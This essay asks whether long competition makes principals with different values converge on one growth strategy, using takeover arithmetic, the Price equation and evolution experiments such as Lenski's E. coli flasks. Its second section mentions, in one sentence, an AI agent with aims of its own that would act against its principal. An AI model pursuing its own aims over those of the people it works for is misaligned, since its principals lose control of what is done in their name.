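# Convergence and Contingency: Do Competitors with Different Values End Up with the Same Growth-Maximizing Strategy?

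## What would it mean for competitors to converge?

Separate things converge when they become more alike. Biologists use the word for lineages that independently arrive at similar traits, and economists use it for firms, investors or countries whose behaviour or incomes become more similar. An outcome is contingent when it depends on events that could easily have gone otherwise. Where contingency is strong, competitors who face the same conditions may stay different for good. Both ideas bear on whether people, firms or states that compete for a very long time all end up with whichever strategy grows fastest, or whether early accidents and differences of purpose keep their strategies different.

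Suppose a dynasty wants its descendants to keep the family estate, a charity wants fewer children to die of malaria, and a state wants secure borders. All three bid for the same land, company shares and skilled people, and all three act mostly through others: managers, lawyers, officials and, increasingly, AI systems. Economists call those who act for others agents, and the person, firm or state they act for a principal. A manager who enriches himself, or an AI system with aims of its own, would raise the separate question of whether the principal is the one competing at all. The question here is what competition does to principals whose agents do exactly what they ask.

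A principal's values are what it wants for its own sake. Its strategy is how it saves, invests, competes and spends. The dynasty and the charity could both reinvest 95% of their income in the same index fund and still differ about what the money is for. Two charities with the same aim could follow opposite strategies, one spending everything within a decade and the other building an endowment. The growth-maximizing strategy is the one that makes resources grow fastest over the long run in a given environment. Values and strategy still affect each other, since a charity that buys bed nets this year has less to invest next year.

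### Alike in what?

Competitors can become more alike in performance, in strategy or in values, and one kind of convergence does not imply the others. Suppose that after a century all three principals grow at 5% a year, the dynasty through farmland, the charity through patents and the state through ports. They have converged only in performance. If all three had sold these assets and bought the same portfolio, they would have converged in strategy. They would have converged in values only if the family, the charity's trustees and the government had come to want the same things.

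Evolution experiments give a reason to distinguish performance from strategy. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) reviewed many experiments in which researchers let separate populations, mostly of microbes, adapt to the same conditions. Fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, was the most repeatable result, while the underlying traits and genetic changes diverged more. Populations with similar fitness in the conditions where they had evolved commonly performed differently in other environments. Bacteria don't have values in the sense that a charity does, so this evidence bears only on performance and strategy, and any conclusion about values needs a further argument.

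### Takeover and adoption

Strategies can become alike in two ways. In convergence by adoption, competitors change their strategies, as when the charity sees that the dynasty's way of investing works better and copies it. In convergence by takeover, one type outgrows the rest until it holds nearly everything, so the population becomes effectively uniform without any competitor changing its strategy.

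If two principals start with equal resources and never change their strategies, and one grows at 5% a year while the other grows at 4%, the faster one holds 1 / (1 + (1.04/1.05)^t) of their combined resources after t years. Its share is about 72% after 100 years and 99% after 500. If the slower one grew at 4.9% instead, the faster one would hold only about 52% after 100 years and 62% after 500.

| Years | Share of the faster principal, 5% against 4% | Share of the faster principal, 5% against 4.9% |
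|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 62% | 51% |
| 100 | 72% | 52% |
| 200 | 87% | 55% |
| 500 | 99% | 62% |

The direction is the same in both cases, but with the smaller gap the faster principal needs about 4,800 years to reach 99%. A proof that the fastest-growing strategy wins in the limit may therefore be of little use to someone who cares about the next two centuries, especially since wars, confiscations and changes of leadership make growth rates unlikely to hold steady for thousands of years.

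A principal can also lose share while its resources grow. The principal that grows at 4% has about 50 times its original holdings after a century. That may satisfy a charity that wants to pay for a fixed number of bed nets, but it won't satisfy a state that wants to be stronger than its neighbour.

The geneticist George Price found a way to separate the two processes in one line of algebra. Let z be any measurable feature of a principal's strategy, w the factor by which its resources grow over some period, and W the average of w, with each principal counting in proportion to its initial resources. Then:

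change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

The covariance, Cov(w, z), captures takeover, and it is large when the principals with a high z also grow fast. The expectation, E(w × Δz), depends on the principals' own changes, Δz, and captures adoption, or strictly any change of strategy, copied or not. Suppose z is the growth rate itself in the example of 5% and 4%, so that the average growth rate starts at 4.5%. In the first year, takeover raises this average by about 0.0024 percentage points. If the slower principal copied the faster one at the end of that year, adoption would add almost 0.5 points, about 200 times as much.

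Copying also stops takeover, because two principals who grow at the same rate keep their current shares. The slower one keeps about 28% if it copies after 100 years, but less than 1% if it copies after 500. The long-run weight of its values therefore depends on how soon it copies.

Takeover and imitation can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Biologists describe takeover with the replicator equation, in which a type's share rises in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population average. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that the same equation is the limit of an imitation process in which players compare their momentary payoffs and decide whether to keep or change their strategies. Copying requires a user of the better strategy to meet a non-user, and such meetings are rare when either group is small, so the strategy spreads along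 an S-shaped curve. Takeover follows the same curve when the growth rates are fixed.

One strategy's share of the world's resources can climb along such a curve because rivals copy it (adoption) or because they dwindle (takeover). The curve alone doesn't show which happened, but records of individual principals could. The difference matters because takeover spreads the winner's values along with its strategy, while adoption lets each principal keep its own values.

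### Contingency and path dependence

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty distinguished two senses of contingency in the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of replaying the history of life. In the unpredictability sense, identical ancestors in identical environments can still evolve in different directions because random mutations arise in different orders. In the causal-dependence sense, the outcome depends on the state from which a lineage started. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip and carries no trace of its past. Whales, by contrast, lack legs as fish do, but they had four-legged ancestors and still carry rudimentary pelvises.

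Both senses of contingency also apply to principals. If the charity and the state begin with the same resources and information, and the charity happens to hire the person who works out a better way to invest, their later difference is contingent in the sense of unpredictability. If the state does well because it began with a coastline, its success is contingent in the sense of causal dependence. Zachary Blount, writing in American Scientist (2017), quotes Beatty's statement combining the two senses, that history matters when the future depends on "a particular past that was not bound to happen, but did".

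In the example of 5% and 4%, the winning strategy is contingent in neither sense. It wins from any starting point, though slowly. If the faster principal starts with only 1% of the resources, it catches up after about 480 years and holds 99% after about 960. The same strategy also wins in every replay, but the values that win with it can differ, because which principal has the faster strategy may be pure chance. If the charity finds it, most of the world's resources are eventually spent on preventing malaria, and if the state does, they are spent on defending its borders.

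Beatty returned to the question of how such accidents arise in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*. A replay from a slightly altered start shows that small differences can have large effects, but does not explain how the small difference arose. In a replay from an identical start, chance produces the difference and later events enlarge it.

Competition may not remove such accidents. McConwell and Currie (2017), in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, argue that natural selection can be a source of contingency, because its results depend on which heritable traits a population has and whether those traits coincide with the right environment. The same seems likely for competition among principals. It can only spread strategies that somebody has tried, and a strategy tried a generation too early may fail and leave no imitators.

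Eric Desjardins, also a philosopher of biology, described the role of history more precisely. His thesis, *Historicity in biology* (2009), starts from the idea that the most basic property of a historical process is its capacity to retain information from the past. *Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) summarizes the three conditions he later gave: there were several possible past states, there are several possible outcomes, and the probability of an outcome depends on which past occurred. If a process must take the right turn at two forks to reach some outcome, with an even chance at each, the outcome has a probability of 0.25. If an earlier event cuts the chance at the first fork to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.1.

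Desjardins separates dependence on initial conditions from path dependence. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, illustrates the former with a man exposed to radiation at Chernobyl, whose chance of dying from it depends largely on the dose. In a path-dependent process, the odds also depend on events along the way and their order. A state that builds a navy and then loses its colonies is in a different position from one that loses its colonies and then builds a navy.

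Economists often use "path dependence" more loosely. Wong (2020), in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, points out that a common economic definition requires only that earlier steps change the probabilities of later ones. A process can meet that definition and still have one inevitable end. Desjardins requires more than one possible end, with the possible ends depending on the route taken. This is the sense that matters for whether competitors stay different. Wong also reports Desjardins's view that path dependence is stronger when the possible ends are less alike, when fewer routes lead to a given end, and when the odds of each end differ more from route to route.

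A contingent outcome can still be highly predictable, as Ereshefsky and Turner argue. Wong's variation on the bowl has two wells, and a marble settles in the well on the side where it is released. If a right-handed person releases the marble, it will almost always settle on the right, although the shape of the bowl does not rule out the left. Similarly, if a hundred investment firms look alike, but all began under the same law with managers from the same few schools, we can infer little from their similarity about whether competition would have made firms with other beginnings look the same.

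### Three possible answers

An adaptive landscape in biology is a map of all possible designs, in which neighbours differ by one change and height represents fitness. Natural selection tends to push a population uphill. For principals, the designs are strategies and height is long-run growth. If there is only one peak, every uphill route eventually leads to the same strategy, but if there are several, competitors could end up with different ones.

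Convergence could mean that long competition ends with one strategy and one set of values. This could happen through takeover, if a single principal, or a group with the same values, grows faster than everyone else and nobody copies it in time. It could also happen through adoption, if only those who value growth for its own sake can follow the growth-maximizing strategy, or if following that strategy for generations changes what a principal wants.

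Convergence could also mean that competitors adopt the same strategy but keep different values. The dynasty, the charity and the state would all come to save and invest in the same way and would differ only in what they eventually did with the proceeds. This requires that rivals can copy the best strategy, that they do so before takeover has gone far, and that following it does not force them to give up permanently the things they wanted resources for.

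The remaining answer is that competitors permanently differ in both strategy and values. This could happen because there are several peaks, or because competition never corrects some accidents. Growth gaps too small to matter in the time available would look much the same, so lasting difference is hard to establish by observation. In the example of 5% and 4% growth, the split after a century is 72 to 28, and the two competitors still have distinct strategies and values. An observer could easily mistake this takeover in progress for a stable division.

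## Do populations that start out identical end up the same?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the early animal fossils of the Burgess Shale in Canada, Stephen Jay Gould argued that each replay of life's history would produce a different living world. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again in a million replays. He reasoned that a major change at any step would alter the result, because the result depends on "everything that came before" (quoted at more length in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*). Gould also thought nobody could test this, writing that "we can't possibly perform the experiment".

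The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris took the opposite view. He argued from the many traits that have evolved independently in separate lineages that natural selection repeatedly produces the same few solutions, and that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited" (quoted in American Scientist). If the same holds for principals, luck affects only how they reach one of a few strategies, whereas on Gould's view it could determine the strategy itself.

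Biologists have since run Gould's experiment on a small scale, mostly with microbes, which reproduce quickly and survive freezing. In a parallel replay, researchers start several populations from one ancestor, keep them under the same conditions and compare the results. In an analytic replay, they revive frozen samples from several points in one population's past, let each evolve again, and count how often a particular outcome evolves. If it evolves more often from later samples than from earlier ones, something that happened in between made it more likely. Conway Morris, in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), called such frozen bacterial lines the best available approximation to re-running the tape.

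The laboratory version leaves out much of what Gould had in mind, including asteroid strikes, changing climates and most other species, so similar results in every flask would not refute him. Different results would be more informative, because flasks with the same ancestor and the same broth could diverge only through random mutation and the chance loss of some cells.

### Twelve flasks since 1988

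The longest of these experiments began in 1988, when the evolutionary biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one cell. Each lives in a flask of broth in which a small supply of glucose limits growth. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where the cells multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. Every 75 days, or about 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a living sample of each population. No cells arrive from outside and the bacteria don't have sex, so all new variation comes from mutation. Even a very useful mutation can disappear if its carriers happen to be among the 99% of cells left behind.

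The founders were identical except for a deliberate, single change in their DNA that determines whether they can use the sugar arabinose. Six populations can use it and six cannot, but this does not affect growth in the flasks. The two kinds form red and white colonies on a suitable plate, so researchers can mix them in one flask for a day and then count the cells of each kind. Relative fitness is the number of doublings one competitor achieves divided by the number the other achieves. If the rival grows a hundredfold in a day, a type with a relative fitness of 1.1 grows about 158-fold (100^1.1).

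Barrick, Blount and colleagues (2023) reported in *Daily Transfers, Archiving Populations, and Measuring Fitness in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* that the cultures had passed 77,000 generations. By then the cultures had moved from Michigan State University to Texas, where they spent 7,000 generations. They returned to Michigan in September 2025 at generation 82,000, as Barrick (2025) reported in *Return of the coli*, and the laboratory froze the samples for generation 82,500 that November. At 25 years each, 82,000 human generations would take about two million years. The experiment is still running, and Barrick (2026) advertised in *LTEE–Help Wanted!* for someone to manage its daily work.

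### What repeated and what did not

All 12 populations became much fitter than their ancestor, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their cells are larger and grow faster on glucose. Many have lost the ability to grow on substances that the broth does not contain. Beneficial mutations accumulated in many of the same genes. In one of them, *nadR*, mutations spread through all 12 populations (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

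The exact mutations rarely match. Many different changes to a gene can disable it, and if the benefit comes from losing the gene's function, selection does not favour one of them over another. An exact match can still happen by chance. In 2024 the laboratory's manager, Alexa Morton, found red colonies in a population that had always produced white ones. At generation 80,000 there was one red colony among a hundred or so white ones, and by generation 80,500 about half were red. Morton first suspected contamination, as she describes in *Ara+3: The Red Scare* (2024), but sequencing showed that the red cells had exactly reversed the single DNA change that separated the two founding strains in 1988. Nobody had seen this before in the experiment. The change does not affect growth in the flasks, so it presumably spread because the cells carrying it also had a beneficial mutation.

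Mutation rates diverged too. Half of the populations evolved much higher rates, so the number of mutations that each has collected varies greatly.

Fitness itself is very similar across the populations, but small differences have persisted. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 new competitions that follow the populations to generation 60,000. It compares a hyperbolic curve, such as 1 + at/(b + t), where t is time, with a power-law curve, such as (1 + bt)^a. On the hyperbolic curve, fitness approaches a ceiling of 1 + a. On the power-law curve, it rises ever more slowly but without limit. The power law fitted the new data better. There were also small but statistically significant differences in fitness between populations, and differences in mutation rate explained only part of them.

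Blount and colleagues take the lasting gaps as a sign that the populations are climbing different peaks of the adaptive landscape. This seems only partly plausible to me, since populations climbing the same slope at different speeds would also show gaps for a very long time. Because fitness shows no sign of leveling off, we can't yet distinguish the two explanations from the data.

The populations differ more when conditions change. Clones from the 12 populations varied widely in fitness when researchers first moved them from glucose to another sugar, maltose. In *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* (2019), Card, LaBar and colleagues exposed strains from the experiment to antibiotics their lineages had not encountered for decades. Most were more sensitive than their ancestor, and some were less able to evolve resistance. Principals who grow equally fast under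 one set of laws and prices might likewise fare very differently after a war or a change in the tax code.

Other experiments have had similar results. The review by Blount and colleagues covers 51 studies of 17 species, 35 of which used parallel replays, and some found sharp splits. Collins and Bell found two starkly different responses among five populations of algae that evolved under raised carbon dioxide. A more recent experiment, in which *E. coli* spent long periods without fresh nutrients, produced both patterns, as the title of *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* indicates.

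Lenski's 12 populations never meet, so they can't displace or copy one another, and any change that recurs across the flasks arose independently in each. Principals can watch their rivals, which should make their strategies converge more easily than those of the bacteria. But the bacteria have a constant environment and started out almost identical, and neither is true of firms or states.

### One population in twelve

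The clearest difference between the flasks involves citrate, an acid found in citrus fruit. The broth contains it because it helps the bacteria take up iron. Leon and colleagues trace the amount to a 1950 recipe that included extra citrate to improve a method of isolating mutants with penicillin. Later laboratories kept the recipe even though they no longer needed the extra citrate. The broth has about 12 citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but the ancestral bacteria could not use citrate as food. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally active only without oxygen, and the flasks contain plenty of oxygen.

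In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, the researcher Tim Cooper noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the other 11. Its bacteria were growing on citrate, and their numbers had risen several-fold. None of the other populations had evolved this ability even after 65,000 generations.

The population might have evolved citrate use through a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time. Alternatively, earlier mutations that had spread for other reasons might have made citrate use easier to evolve in this population. If evolution is rerun from samples taken early and late in the population's history, both should evolve citrate use equally often if the cause was a single rare mutation, but late samples should do so more often if earlier mutations mattered.

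In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted the population with clones from 16 points in its frozen record. Over about three years, Blount tested more than 40 trillion cells and saw citrate use evolve again 17 times, always from clones of generation 20,000 or later. Something that happened by generation 20,000 had evidently raised the odds, but they remained low, with fewer than one success for every two trillion cells tested.

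Blount, Erik Quandt and other collaborators then worked out much of what had happened, which Blount describes in American Scientist. Early on, cells spread that consumed glucose faster but leaked acetate, the acid in vinegar, into the broth. Just before generation 20,000, a mutant appeared that switched to the leaked acetate sooner, and its descendants lived alongside the glucose specialists. Two more mutations improved growth on acetate by altering the cycle of reactions that processes it. Citrate passes through the same cycle, so these cells were prepared to live on citrate before they could take it up.

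Around generation 31,000, a mutation in one of the acetate specialists copied a stretch of DNA and placed the copy beside the original. This put the gene for the citrate carrier next to a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present, so the cells could take up a little citrate. Later mutations improved the uptake until citrate users dominated the population around generation 33,000. Several other populations had one or both of the first two kinds of acetate mutation, but none had all three.

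Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, found that one of these acetate mutations, in an enzyme called citrate synthase, helped the first weak citrate users survive. Once the bacteria had become good at using citrate, the same mutation harmed them, and new mutations then reduced the enzyme's activity to below its ancestral level. Someone who saw only the later bacteria would have had trouble guessing that their lineage had ever needed the original mutation.

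### Why an early benefit disappeared and came back

Leon and colleagues asked how the crucial mutation would have affected a strain's ability to compete if it had occurred earlier. They inserted an active copy of the carrier gene into strains from different points in the population's history and competed each modified strain against its unmodified version. They then grouped neighbouring strains on the family tree that responded similarly to the insertion.

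| Strains on the lineage that led to citrate use | Effect of the active gene on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The ancestor would probably have benefited slightly from using citrate, although the evidence is weak and the interval extends down to zero. By generation 10,000, other mutations had made using citrate harmful. In five of the strains tested, some of them on side branches, the active citrate gene cut fitness by more than 20%, mainly by delaying the start of growth each day. Later mutations removed this penalty, and by generation 29,000 using citrate was beneficial again.

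The early gain did not last because more beneficial mutations were available. Suppose a citrate mutant with an advantage of 1.7% and a glucose mutant with an advantage of 10% appear in the same flask in equal numbers. In a day the citrate mutant grows about 108-fold and the glucose mutant about 158-fold. After a month the glucose mutant outnumbers the citrate mutant by nearly 100,000 to one. By generation 29,000 the large gains on glucose had mostly run out, so an advantage of 2.4% exceeded that of a typical successful mutation, and citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

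On this account, citrate use was about as valuable at the beginning as at the end, and mainly the alternatives it competed with changed. Something similar could happen to the charity or the state. An investment that would eventually pay very well, but pays only slightly at first, may attract nobody while quicker gains remain, and pursuing those gains may make the investment unusable later.

Leon and colleagues also identified a possible cause of the lost benefit, a mutation in *nadR* that arose on the same branch of the family tree as the penalty. They have not shown that it was the cause. If it was, a beneficial change that occurred in all 12 populations may have closed off the route to using citrate in all of them. They also tested whether the mixture of types in the flask had helped the citrate users, and found no support for this.

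### Is it contingent if starving cells do it in weeks?

The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes a study in the Journal of Bacteriology that disputed Lenski's view that history explains the long delay. Other laboratories have obtained strong citrate users from ordinary *E. coli* within eight weeks, and sometimes in less than one, compared with about 15 years in Lenski's flask. The mutations that researchers identified activated the same two carrier proteins as in Lenski's population. Critics argue that if any strain can do this within two months, the ability is unlikely to depend on one population's particular history.

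Leon and colleagues reply that those experiments favored citrate use far more strongly than Lenski's. The cells went without glucose for days or weeks, with citrate as a possible food. Cells that couldn't use citrate didn't grow during that time, so a mutant that could use even a little had the advantage whatever its other genes were, and mutations that improved growth on glucose couldn't compete with it. In Lenski's flasks, the cells go without glucose for only about 16 to 18 hours a day, and a mutation that delays the next day's growth puts a cell at a disadvantage.

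The reply seems right about the mechanism, but it implies that the critics are partly right too. The ancestor could always have evolved the ability, and history affected whether the ability was beneficial and whether the cells that had it outlasted their competitors. How contingent an outcome is therefore depends on the environment as well as on the lineage. Nearly every population evolves the same solution when the alternative is starvation, but when easier food was available, only one of 12 populations had evolved it after 31,000 generations, and the others still may.

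This case is one event in one population, so we can't tell from it how often such innovations happen. It does show that a small difference between flasks can have no visible effect for thousands of generations and then a large one. Evolution became more repeatable again after the innovation. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment*, let citrate users evolve for 2,500 generations, some in the usual broth and some in broth without glucose, and found many of the same mutations in separate lineages.

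### A less fit lineage that won

Blount and colleagues describe how Woods and colleagues used analytic replays to study another of the 12 populations. The replays started from four closely related clones, taken very early in the population's history from two competing lineages. The clones from the lineage that eventually won were less fit than those from the lineage that died out. In the replays, the eventual winners again tended to come out ahead, which suggests that their original success was not a fluke. They were more evolvable, meaning more likely to produce beneficial mutations of large effect, because a mutation at one place in the genome altered the value of a mutation at another.

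This complicates the arithmetic of takeover, which assumed that growth rates stay fixed. Suppose two principals start with equal resources. One grows at a constant 5% a year. The other grows at 4% for 50 years, then finds an improvement that its rival cannot use and grows at 6% from then on. The slower one holds about 38% of the total after 50 years, draws level shortly after year 100, and holds about 72% by year 200. Growth in the first 50 years would have wrongly predicted which one was larger by year 200. The late improvement helps only if the slower principal survives long enough to find it, as Woods's less fit lineage did.

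A population's evolution can depend as much on its rival's history as on its own. Meyer and colleagues replayed the evolution of a virus that had gained the ability to enter *E. coli* through a different receptor. They found that gaining this ability depended on mutations in the bacteria, which were evolving at the same time.

### Several types in one flask

Even within a single flask, competition often leaves more than one type. Many of Lenski's populations contain two or more lineages that have coexisted for thousands of generations. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) found that at least three lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations in one of these populations before it evolved the ability to use citrate.

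Such coexistence needs frequency dependence, in which a strategy's payoff depends on how many rivals use it. Cells that live on leaked acetate do well while they are rare, because each has plenty, and less well as they multiply. Suppose that one investment strategy returns 6% a year minus two percentage points times its share of all resources, and that its rival always returns 5%. The first strategy outgrows the second while its share is below half and falls behind when its share is above half, so the split settles at 50 to 50.

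The evolution of citrate use added to this diversity. In *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) showed that citrate users release substances into the broth, including succinate, fumarate and malate, and that both they and the cells that cannot use citrate evolved to grow on these. Cells that had relied on glucose alone now had at least five resources in the flask, which the two types shared or divided between them.

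After more than 10,000 generations of coexistence, the cells that couldn't use citrate died out. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) concludes that a rare accident eliminated them, probably a disturbance in the conditions of the experiment. Turner and her colleagues had expected to find that a better citrate user had evolved and driven them out. To test this, they restarted the population from two frozen samples, one taken within 500 generations of the extinction and the other several thousand generations older, and ran 20 copies of each for 500 generations. The type survived in all 40 replays, and it could even reinvade the population that had lost it. Without the frozen samples, the extinction would have looked like the result of competition, and historians of business or of states have no such samples.

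In *Rediversification following ecotype isolation reveals hidden adaptive potential*, Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2024) took communities of two coexisting types from Lenski's experiment, isolated one type and let it evolve alone. It consistently split into two types again, and did so in similar ways even when the original communities were separated by more than 30,000 generations of evolution. The new type grew much like the removed type, but the two differed in how they responded to running out of food and how well they survived it.

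## Do populations with different histories converge under the same conditions?

Lenski's 12 populations shared both an ancestor and an environment. The dynasty, the charity and the state, by contrast, already have different assets, skills and habits when they bid for the same land. Their closest biological parallel is therefore an experiment in which populations diverge before they face the same conditions.

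Researchers can test this with what Blount and colleagues call a historical difference experiment. In the first phase, the populations evolve separately and each collects its own mutations. In the second, researchers move them all to one new environment and see whether their differences shrink. Some teams give all the populations the same environment in the first phase, so that only chance separates them, while others use several environments. Others collect wild strains, which already have different histories. Of the 51 studies in the review, 14 used some version of this design.

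### From glucose to maltose

Travisano and colleagues (1995) were the first to use the design to measure the effect of history explicitly. They took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations in the same broth with maltose in place of glucose. The clones varied greatly in fitness on maltose at first, because their ability to use it was a side effect of whichever mutations had spread on glucose. By the end, most of that variation had disappeared.

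The nested design separates the effects of adaptation, chance and history. Adaptation changes the average fitness of all the populations. Chance produces differences among the three populations that share a founder, since they began identical and lived under the same conditions. History produces differences between families with different founders, beyond those expected from chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two founders have fitnesses of 0.70 and 1.10 on maltose. After 1,000 generations, the weaker founder's three descendant populations are at 1.20, 1.22 and 1.24, and the stronger founder's are at 1.23, 1.25 and 1.27. Average fitness has risen from 0.90 to about 1.24, and the gap between the two groups' averages has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.03. Chance could explain a gap that small, since populations from the same founder differ by up to 0.04. If the two averages had ended at 1.00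 and 1.40, every population would have adapted, but the effect of history would not have shrunk. The real populations came much closer to the first pattern.

However, the conditions favored convergence. The founders had evolved separately for only 2,000 generations, in the same broth, and maltose is just two linked glucose units. The result also shows convergence only in performance, and populations can reach similar fitness by different genetic routes.

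Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013), as summarized by Blount and colleagues, took 60 lines of a plant virus that had adapted to different hosts, or to alternating pairs of hosts, and passed them all through tobacco plants 15 times. The lines came to behave alike on tobacco, but their genes still clearly showed the effects of their earlier hosts.

In another experiment in the same survey, Bennett and Lenski (2007) let 24 populations of *E. coli* evolve at 32, 37 or 42°C, or at alternating temperatures, and then moved them all to 20°C for 2,000 generations. Every population became fitter at 20°C, and its earlier temperature had no noticeable effect on the size of the gain. At 40°C, however, 15 of the 24 had become significantly less fit, while one had become fitter. Observing the populations only at 20°C would not have shown which of them could survive a return to the heat.

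### Catching up in yeast

The founders in a much larger experiment with baker's yeast differed far more. In *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast*, Jerison, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2017) crossed a laboratory strain with a wine strain and chose 230 of the offspring as founders, any two of which differed at about 25,000 places in their DNA. The team started eight populations from each founder, 1,840 in all, and let half evolve at a comfortable 30°C and half in a poorer medium at 37°C, for 500 generations.

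Founders that were less fit in an environment improved faster there, so a founder that was unusually fit at 37°C, compared with its fitness at 30°C, tended to improve slowly at 37°C but not at 30°C. Measurement noise can't explain much of this pattern. Noise would make founders with unluckily low readings seem to catch up when their descendants were measured, but real genetic differences accounted for about 99% of the variation in the founders' measured fitness.

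Much of the catching up involved one gene, *KRE33*, which helps the cell build ribosomes, which make its proteins. The table below compares founders that inherited the better version of the region containing this gene with those that inherited the worse version. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Temperature | Initial lead of founders with the better version | Average gain, better version | Average gain, worse version | Approximate lead after 500 generations |
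|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 9 points | 5.0 points | 8.3 points | 6 points |
| 37°C | 19 points | 11.5 points | 20.3 points | 10 points |

The weaker group closed more than a third of the gap at 30°C and nearly half at 37°C. It is unclear whether it would have closed the rest, since 500 generations is short and gains may slow as the gap narrows.

The two groups also improved in different ways. The team sequenced 254 of the evolved populations and found 108 probably functional mutations in *KRE33* and nine related genes, all in descendants of founders with the worse version. These populations were apparently compensating for an inherited defect. Of 15 mutations in three genes from a different pathway, 14 occurred in descendants of founders with the better version. Similarly, a charity with chaotic accounts and a state with slow courts could both grow faster after making different reforms,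 and end up growing at similar rates.

Blount and colleagues cite this experiment as showing a strong tendency for later adaptation to erase history, but Jerison and colleagues' figures only partly support this. A founder's genes explained 61% of the variation in improvement at 30°C and 65% at 37°C. Most of that effect comes from less fit founders catching up, since a founder's initial fitness accounts for about 68% of the genetic effect at 30°C and 80% at 37°C. The remaining 32% and 20% depend on which genes a founder had, not on how fit it was, and could produce lasting differences.

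### Populations that did not converge

In some experiments, even close relatives failed to converge. Burch and Chao started with a single virus that carried a harmful mutation and let two populations recover from it through compensating mutations. Genome Biology's *Can't get there from here* (2000) reports that the two populations then repeatedly evolved towards different maximum levels of fitness. One of them ended with a lower average fitness than the clone it started from.

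That decline suggests that the clone was already on a local peak of the adaptive landscape, where every small change makes things worse. New mutations could then only lower the average, even if a higher peak existed elsewhere. A principal in this position would look inefficient beside its rival but could not improve through small reforms.

Moore and Woods let strains of *E. coli* from different host animals adapt to a broth with little glucose. The strains improved at significantly different rates, and their initial fitness did not explain the differences, although it explained most of the differences among the yeast. This may be because all the yeast founders came from one cross and carried reshuffled versions of the same two sets of genes, whereas the bacterial strains had long been evolving separately in the wild.

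*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, a later paper by Moore with Smith, Smith and others, distinguishes between a population's deep history (the lineage it comes from) and its shallow history (its recent adaptation to a particular environment). Fitness depended on both, but only shallow history created predictable patterns. If principals are similar, a state's founding several centuries ago will affect how it fares in an open market, but we might be able to predict only the effects of its recent history, such as a period of wartime planning.

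### Proteins from the distant past

To measure how much predictability falls as histories diverge, researchers need starting points separated by known distances. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (2021), Xie, Pu, Joseph Thornton and colleagues obtained them by reconstructing extinct proteins. They inferred the ancestral sequences from those of living species, made the corresponding genes and tested what the proteins did.

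One study examined the BCL-2 family of proteins, which helps control whether an animal's cells die. Its members work by binding to other proteins. Human MCL-1 binds strongly to two partners, BID and NOXA, while human BCL-2 binds strongly only to BID. Reconstructions of ancestral proteins indicate that the common ancestor of MCL-1 and BCL-2, which predates the last common ancestor of all animals, bound both partners, and that the BCL-2 branch later lost the ability to bind NOXA.

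The team chose six starting proteins, two human and four ancestral. Three of them could bind both partners and had to lose the ability to bind NOXA, and the other three had to gain it. They put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria, and engineered the bacteria so that the virus could reproduce well only if its protein bound the right partners. They ran the experiment four times from each starting protein. Each run lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

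All 24 runs produced the desired binding, but through very different amino acid changes. Of the 100 changes that became reasonably common in at least one run, 73 appeared in only one. On average, two runs that began from the same protein differed in 78% of the changes they had acquired, while two that began from different proteins but faced the same selection differed in 92%.

Xie and colleagues separated chance from history much as Travisano and colleagues had done, but they measured genetic variance, the probability that two randomly drawn copies differ at a given site. Chance made this variance about 30% higher among runs from the same protein than within a single run, and history made it about 80% higher again among runs from different proteins. The two effects multiply, for a combined increase of about 2.4-fold.

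The effect of history grew with the distance between the starting proteins, while the effect of chance stayed roughly constant. For the two human proteins, the estimated effect of history was about three times that of chance.

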